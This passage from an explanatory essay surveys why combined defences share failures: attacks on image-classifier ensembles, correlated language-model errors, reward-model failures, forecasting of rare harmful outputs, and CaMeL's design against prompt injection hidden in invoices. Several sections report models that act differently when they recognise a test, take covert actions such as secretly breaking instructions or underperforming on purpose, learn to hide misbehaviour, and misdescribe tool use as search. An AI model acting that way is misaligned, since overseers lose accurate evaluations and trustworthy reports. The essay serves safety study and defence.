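| Third, fooled | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 3 | 8 |

A plain average chooses "dog" because of the third member's 20. CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest score from all its scores. This leaves "cat" and "dog" with 0 and −2 from the first member, 0 and −3 from the second, and −20 and 0 from the third. It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each label, which changes nothing here. The version for separate models then takes the median score for each label, which is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so it chooses "cat". But like a majority vote, CrossMax can choose the wrong label if the attacker fools two of the three members.

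Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels instead of 10. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Without adversarial training, they reported accuracy under attack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, both better than the best earlier results.

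Two groups of researchers then attacked the defence independently and pooled their results. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the developers' published code and got these accuracies:

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
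| Adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The original test suffered from gradient masking. Its attacks followed the direction in which the loss rises fastest, but the defence's random changes and combining rule made that direction unreliable, so the attacks missed pictures that would still fool the classifier. Pictures made to fool a version with a plain average instead of CrossMax worked better against the real defence than pictures made directly against it.

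A simple check would have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have a small change that altered its label. When they ran the original attack on this network, it found such a change only 60% of the time. Because the attack missed 40% of the planted weaknesses, it can't show that a real defence has few weaknesses.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued that attacks on their network produce changes people can interpret, such as cat-like features when the target label is "cat". Adversarially trained networks often have this property, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can have it without being robust, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's does.

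The re-test used only 100 pictures from each collection, so its results are uncertain by a few percentage points, but that can't account for a fall from 62% to 11%. It did not cover the adversarially trained versions, because the developers had not released them, so the 78% and 51% are unconfirmed. The earliest version of the re-test also had a bug, found by Fort, that allowed changes up to ten times too large. Even with the corrected figures, the ensemble is far less robust than a single network with good adversarial training, which by 2024 reached about 74% on CIFAR-10.

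### Why the members share weaknesses

One explanation is that classifiers learn the same fragile clues because those clues really do predict the label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed this in 2019. They call a measurement that a network makes on a picture a feature. For two labels, written *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\text{average of } y\,f(x) \;\ge\; \rho > 0$$

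It is robust if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

$$\text{average of } \min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training favours such features because using them lowers the loss on unaltered pictures.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated an experiment by Ilyas's team. They slightly altered each training picture so that an existing network gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the new labels look like nonsense, with dogs labelled as ships and frogs as cats. But a new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 46.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while guessing would give 10%. It had learned from patterns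 that people can't see but that also occur in ordinary pictures.

Two networks trained on similar photographs therefore tend to learn the same patterns, even if separate teams built them with different designs. An attack that changes one of these patterns can then fool both, just as one blight damaged many different corn hybrids that shared Texas cytoplasm.

Springer and colleagues also asked how these fragile features relate to the ones people recognize. They took a network that should have learned only fragile features and tested it on pictures in which only robust features were informative. It still labelled between 21% and 39% of them correctly, well above chance. They conclude that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, and aren't just quirks of one dataset. If they are right, cleaning the data won't remove the overlap.

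They also found that attacks made on adversarially trained classifiers transfer better to other classifiers than attacks made on ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that an attacker can fool an adversarially trained classifier only by altering the more meaningful patterns, which other classifiers also use. Adding such a classifier to an ensemble may therefore give an attacker a better model for developing attacks.

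Hardening can make a pair of classifiers safer even when it increases the overlap between their failures. In an invented example, two classifiers each fail on 50% of attacked pictures, independently of each other, so both fail on 25%. After hardening, each fails on 20%, but when one fails, the other also fails 75% of the time, so both fail on 15%. A designer who assumed independence would have expected 4%. The experiments by Springer and colleagues concern transfer from hardened classifiers to others, so they do not establish how often two hardened classifiers fail on the same pictures.

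### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies now combine language models, for example by having one write, another check and a third judge. Measurements on ordinary questions suggest that different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they picked randomly among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time.

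Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

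Neither result measures attacks, and two models can be wrong on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. Two excellent models may rarely err together simply because each rarely errs. Still, both results are evidence against assuming that models bought from two companies provide independent checks. They also matter for software. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it so cheap to write many versions of a program that people are experimenting with the method again. If one model writes all the versions, its habitual mistakes may well appear in several of them.

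Joint failure can do more harm during training than in use. Many developers train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its responses, and adjust the first model to produce responses that score highly. If the language model gives harmful help and the reward model scores it highly, training makes that response more likely. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, searched for such cases by attacking both models together. They sorted the failures into types:

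| Type | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Responds safely | Gives a high score to a harmful response written for the test |
| B | Responds harmfully | Gives the response a low score |
| C | Responds harmfully | Gives the response a high score |

In type C nothing inside the system corrects the mistake. Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model first, then used it to retrain the language model, since retraining against a faulty reward model could reinforce the fault. They report the share of responses that a judge model rated completely safe on two sets of harmful requests:

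| Version | StrongReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 79% | 75% |
| Only the language model repaired | 94% | 86% |
| Both models repaired | 97% | 95% |

The full repair used 4,000 attack examples and the partial one used 3,000. But the full repair already reached 91% on HarmBench with 2,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Correcting the judge seems to have helped the model it evaluates.

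Before the repair, 63.5% of attack attempts exposed a failure of some type, and afterwards 4.3% did. Liang and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were type C, so their results don't show whether the two models failed together more often than independence predicts. There was reason to expect that they would, since both belong to the Qwen3 family. The same attack program produced both percentages, and it covers only single messages from a fixed list of topics and tactics.

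A third model, the judge, decided whether each response was harmful. If the judge shared a blind spot with the other two, the failure would not appear in the figures. Liang and colleagues had three people check 100 responses, and the checkers agreed with every "safe" rating. That makes a large shared blind spot unlikely for this kind of attack, though a rare one could have gone undetected.

### Where combining defences does help

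*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) revisits an ensemble based on such codes that Tramèr and colleagues had defeated, and reports that the method resists adaptive attacks when the members are fully independent classifiers. The earlier failure may therefore have come partly from how that ensemble was built. Because re-tests have broken earlier defences, the claim needs confirmation from people who did not design this one.

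Randomized smoothing offers stronger evidence, because it comes with a proof. A network classifies many copies of a picture, perhaps 1,000, each with different random noise, and the most common label wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than a certain total size can alter the winner. If the winning label has probability *p* under noise of size σ, that size is at least

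$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, a label that the program assigns to 90% of the noisy copies is safe against changes of size up to 0.64, and one it assigns to 99% is safe up to 1.16. The program can only estimate *p* from its sample, so there is a small, known chance that the guarantee is wrong.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single network with an ensemble. Averaging several networks makes the answers more consistent under noise, which raises *p* and enlarges the guaranteed region, especially for borderline pictures. This benefit doesn't depend on the members failing on different inputs, because the proof covers the combined classifier. The guarantee covers small changes to pixels but doesn't extend to fog or rotation.

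A combination may also be able to stop safely when its members disagree. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software in which two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between their results turned the lights red. Such a system gives a dangerous result only if both programs make the same mistake. A mail filter can similarly hold a suspicious message for a person to read. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so on the Airbus A310 the two programs that controlled the wing flaps disconnected when they disagreed, and backup procedures took over.

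The strongest argument for layers is that each can use information the others lack. He and colleagues combined three detectors, which examined the picture, the network's inner layers and its final layer, but all of this information comes from the same picture, and the attacker controls every pixel. By contrast, the company checks bank details against past payments, and a sender who can write any text still can't edit the company's records. To get past both layers, the sender would have to break into a supplier's account or persuade an employee to change the records. This advantage follows from the design, and it disappears if the second layer also relies on something the attacker can write, such as a summary of the message.

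### Measuring joint failures under attack

A team can find out how much a particular combination helps by attacking the whole of it. *CARE* (2024), which proposes a platform for testing ensembles in cybersecurity, notes that most evaluations use single or simple attacks and don't assess how attackers adapt. A fairer test would go as follows:

1. Attack each member separately with a fixed amount of effort, and record how often the attack beats the strongest member. Call this share *M*.
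2. Give an attacker the same effort, full knowledge of the members and the combining rule, and the goal of beating the whole combination. Call the share of successes *J*.
3. Compare the two with false alarms held at the same rate, since a combination can look strong merely by blocking more honest messages.

The share of successful attacks that the combination removes is then

$$1 - \frac{J}{M}$$

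Suppose attacks beat the company's three filters 40%, 50% and 60% of the time individually. If the failures were independent, 12% of attacks would beat all three, so the ensemble would cut the attack success rate by 70% compared with the best filter alone. The company tests the ensemble with attacks that each target one filter, and 15% get past all three, which seems to confirm the estimate. But an attacker who targets all three together succeeds 36% of the time. Against that attacker, the ensemble cuts the success rate by only 10%, and the company might do better to spend the money on improving its best filter.

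A low value of *J* is reassuring only if the attacker is strong. To test this, the team should plant weaknesses that all the members share and check whether the attacker finds them. If he misses many, the team needs a better attacker before it can rely on *J*.

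## Can testing find the hidden failures, and what helps if it cannot?

A test that finds no failures still leaves room for some. Suppose the company runs its mail filter on 10,000 fraudulent messages, drawn at random from the fraud it normally receives, and the filter stops them all. If the filter really misses a share *p* of such messages, the chance of this clean result is

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}$$

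That chance drops below 5% once *p* is above about 0.03%, so the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 0.03% of frauds. In general, after *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. A miss rate of 0.03% would still let through 300 frauds in a million. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need three million tests without a failure.

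The limit also applies only to messages that arrive in the same mix as the sample. If the filter misses every message of one rare kind, which makes up one fraud in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 frauds will contain no messages of that kind about 90% of the time. A sender who discovers the rare kind can send nothing else, and all his messages will get through.

Finding a failure doesn't show how often it happens. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft warning that sounds too late under one combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. Finding that combination proves that the system can fail, but not that it fails more often than the rules allow. A test of 10,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in 10,000. Engineers would need to test about a million inputs to see the fault 100 times, and even then their estimate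 of the rate could be off by about 20%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limitation in red-teaming. An automated attacker concentrates on prompts that cause failures, so its results show where a model fails but not how common those prompts are. The paper's method starts with random prompts, keeps the ones that get the worst responses, generates new prompts close to those, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after four stages represent about 0.1⁴ of the original mix, or one in 10,000. The method finds them without testing tens of thousands of prompts.

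Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often 12 language models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates changed substantially when the team generated the random prompts differently, so they offer the figures for comparing models, not as the rates users would experience.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on another try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models, with no attempt to disguise them. The table compares the single answer a model gives when it always picks the likeliest next word with 10,000 answers chosen at random in the usual way:

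| Model | Requests that got a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests that got at least one, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Asking 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered, less safe copy of each model and then corrected for the alteration. If the original gives answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the copy gives it with probability *q*(*x*), each harmful answer counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. Suppose half the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, but it requires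 access to the model's parameters.

This estimates the risk of one request. A developer also needs to know the risk from the worst request that users will send, which may not be in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to forecast it from a much smaller sample. They first estimated, for every request in the sample, the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. They then looked at *Q*(*n*), the probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds, and found that it roughly follows

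$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The method fits the constants *C* and *k* to the ten riskiest requests in the sample. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor. Suppose *Q* is 10⁻⁸ for the riskiest request in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who tried 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly see no failure, but among 100,000 requests the developer should expect one that produces a failure about a tenth of the time.

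When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That helps in deciding whether a risk is negligible, but with an error that large, a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. About a third of the forecasts across all their tests of the worst request were too low, which is the more dangerous error. To save computation, most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. A smaller experiment that counted any answer containing the key information also gave accurate forecasts.

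The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. That assumption fails when attackers adapt, because they reword a request after every refusal and keep whatever wording comes closest to working, rather than drawing requests at random. Angell and colleagues show how much wording can matter even when nobody is trying to attack. They had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times. For one request to Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase.

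Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they studied only attackers who do not adapt. Their forecasts may therefore suit accidents better than attacks. For attacks, a forecast indicates what many unsophisticated attempts would achieve, and a determined attacker may do much better.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make the test sample more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. The share of replacements that break a rule is the forecast of how often the new model will break it after release. OpenAI can then check the forecast against real use.

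OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four releases, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the new method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from the difficult prompts.

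Some errors were much larger. The new model GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce. For GPT-5.4, the method was also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates did.

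Replaying old conversations can't reveal failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The old conversations also contain only what people tried on the old model, so they are a poor guide to attacks invented for the new one.

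### When the model recognizes the test

More testing doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, recognizes 99% of tests and never misbehaves in a test it recognizes. It then fails one test in 10,000. A run of 10,000 tests has a 37% chance of finding nothing. In that case, the usual calculation would put the failure rate below 0.03%, but the real rate is 1%, more than 30 times as high.

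Models can already recognize many tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, so replay removes most of the clues. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question, and a model that notices them won't necessarily act on them.

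In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained models to reason about written rules that forbid covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or deliberately doing badly on a test. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

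To separate the two effects, the team edited the models' written reasoning to describe the situation as either a test or real, then let the models continue. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when it didn't. Schoen and colleagues concluded that recognizing tests might account for part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%. The training may also have made the models more honest, but the tests can't measure by how much.

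More training against the same tests could make this worse, because penalizing visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to hide them and keep misbehaving.

Researchers now distinguish between a model recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026). In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the first two in six models with public parameters. They built a simple measure of each model's internal activity that, given a test prompt and an ordinary chat, identifies the test prompt more than 70% of the time. However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had recognized a test, and the measure hardly predicted which ones did. The test prompts also differed from ordinary chats in subject and style, so the measure may partly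 reflect those differences.

A developer who searches a model's reasoning for mentions of tests may therefore miss many cases in which the model recognises one. The evidence on whether this recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models refuse more requests when they mention a test, but describes this as a correlation. Harmful requests may cause both the refusals and the mentions. In separate experiments on eight models with public parameters, adding or removing mentions of a test changed the answers only slightly. Those experiments used ordinary benchmarks, whereas Schoen and colleagues used situations in which a model could gain by misbehaving, which may explain why the results differ.

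This doubt has already stopped some evaluators from drawing conclusions. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was safe because the model so often mentioned being tested.

The usual response is to make tests more realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares artificial tests with records of AISI's own staff using a coding assistant, to find out whether the task or its surroundings reveal that it is a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes related methods, such as adding a test question to the end of a real working session. Realism is hardest to achieve for the situations that matter most, those in which a model could cause a disaster. No company has a large collection of real examples, so evaluators have to invent them.

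### Proof for a stated set of changes

Some remedies work even if nobody has found the failure. A defender needs to know whether a remedy removes the failure, makes it harder to reach or limits the damage it does.

A proof can rule out failures, but only for the inputs it covers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies described earlier, to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For 49% of the photographs they tested, the classifier's label was correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change of total size up to 0.5.

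That guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no amount of red-teaming could do. But the set is small. Total size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0013$$

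This is about a third of one brightness level out of 255, while the attacks in earlier experiments typically changed each value by up to 8 levels. The other 51% of photographs either get the wrong label or have no guarantee at the smaller size.

Better methods can enlarge the set, but for some tasks there is a mathematical limit to how far. If pictures of every kind were spread evenly over all possible arrangements of colour values, any classifier would fail on at least one kind more than 99% of the time, either by giving the wrong label or because a change of total size 1 would alter the label. Real pictures occupy a tiny part of that space, which weakens the limit. It may not matter for simple pictures such as handwritten digits, but it may be a real obstacle for complex photographs. Nobody has established how large that obstacle is.

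A different kind of guarantee limits how often attacks will succeed. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) study a program that predicts a range for a quantity instead of a single value. They surround each data point with a region containing everything an attacker might turn it into. The risk is the probability that, for a new point, some part of this region falls outside the predicted range. They prove upper and lower limits on this risk that can be calculated from the training data alone, so designers don't have to set data aside for testing. Designers can also calculate the risk for larger regions than the ones they trained against.

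The proof assumes that the data points are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, and the designers have to specify the region. Campi and colleagues mainly study support vector regression, a fairly simple method, and extend the result to related methods, but not to today's large neural networks. Their limits measure the remaining failures without removing them, but designers can use the figures to choose a safer predictor.

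### Limiting what a deceived component can do

Designers can also accept that an attacker will sometimes deceive a model, and restrict what the model can then do. CaMeL, a design from 2025, applies this to AI agents that read e-mail or web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. Suppose an employee asks such an agent to pay this month's invoices. The design, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains in detail, works as follows:

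1. One language model reads only the employee's request and writes a plan as a short program, such as "find the invoices, read the amount and account number on each, and pay them".
2. A second language model reads the invoices and fills in the amounts and account numbers. It can't use any tools or change the plan.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it.
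4. Before each action, the program checks the labels against rules that people have written. One rule might allow payments only to account numbers that come from the company's own records.

If an invoice contains the hidden instruction "forward all e-mail to this address", the second model can't follow it because it has no way to send e-mail. Separating the models isn't enough by itself, because the invoice could still supply a false account number, and the payment would go to that account. The labels prevent this by marking the number as coming from the invoice, so the rule rejects it.

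According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents. But Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, reported in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that an agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The agent must plan before it reads, so it has trouble with tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the gap in completed tasks will shrink as models become better at writing such plans.

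The second model is as easy to deceive as before, so the hidden failure remains, but CaMeL limits the damage to what the plan and the rules permit. If the rules let the invoice determine the amount, an attacker can still inflate it. If the employee asks only for a summary, an attacker can make the summary false without breaking any rule. A mistake in the rules would also be a hidden failure, although a few pages of rules are much easier to check than a neural network.

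Unlike a trained defence, the restriction doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, because no wording can give CaMeL's second model access to a tool it doesn't have. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, attackers got past detectors and trained models by finding wording that these defences didn't recognize.

### Capacity held in reserve

A defender who can't predict the next threat can keep some capacity free for it. In the earlier budget example, the loss from a threat is 1 divided by its share of the budget. The best division between threats A and B gives an expected loss of 1.20 but leaves nothing for an unlisted threat, C.

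If the defender keeps a tenth of the budget in reserve and divides the rest between A and B in the same proportions, expected loss rises by 11%, from 1.20 to 1.33. When C appears, the defender assigns the whole reserve to it, and the loss from each later attack is 10 instead of everything C can reach. Listing C in advance with a tiny probability gave a lower expected loss, 1.22, but it limited the loss from C only to about 110, and the defender had to think of C before it appeared.

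The reserve does not prevent the first attack by C, and it limits the damage from later attacks only if the defender notices C and can use the reserve against it. A fraud department can keep such a reserve by leaving some of its investigators' time free and training them to handle many kinds of cases.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that hardening machine-learning antivirus software against known tricks can make it worse at detecting new malicious programs. It recommends backing up the software with tools that don't use machine learning, which would still be available when the learned part fails.

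Reserves also tend to disappear. In the immune system model by Stromberg and Carlson, each infection turned some of the reserve into memory cells, until almost no uncommitted cells were left. A company is also tempted to use up its reserve, because idle investigators look like waste in every month without a new fraud. The defender probably has to protect the reserve with a fixed rule, like the one in the simulation of hares and tortoises that kept 50 places for each type.

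### Rapid detection and repair

A new attack usually does more harm the longer it works. Suppose a new kind of fraud gets past a company's mail filter ten times on its first day, and the number doubles daily as other senders copy it. If the company repairs the filter at the end of the second day, 30 messages will have got through, compared with 1,270 if it takes until the end of the seventh.

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how quickly a defence can learn from a new attack. They took one example of each kind of attack on a language model, had another model generate many variations, and used these to improve the defence. Their best method trained a detector on the variations. It cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks less like the examples by a factor of more than 15. One example of each kind was enough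 for considerable protection, but the developer still needs that example.

Detection is harder to speed up than repair. The company learns about an obvious fraud within hours, but a convincing false invoice may go unnoticed until the real supplier asks for payment. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the riskiest requests in live use. If the highest estimated probability of a harmful answer keeps rising, the developer gets a warning before the first harmful answer appears. Live monitoring also partly avoids the problem of outdated test samples, because it uses the requests people are sending now. It can't give advance warning of an attack that works on its first attempt.

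Repairing a failure that someone has found leaves the others in place. It can also create new ones, as when adversarial training made a classifier worse on foggy pictures. Even a hurried repair therefore needs at least a quick comparison with the previous version. Repair also comes too late for harm that can't be undone. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, but a developer can't take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them out.
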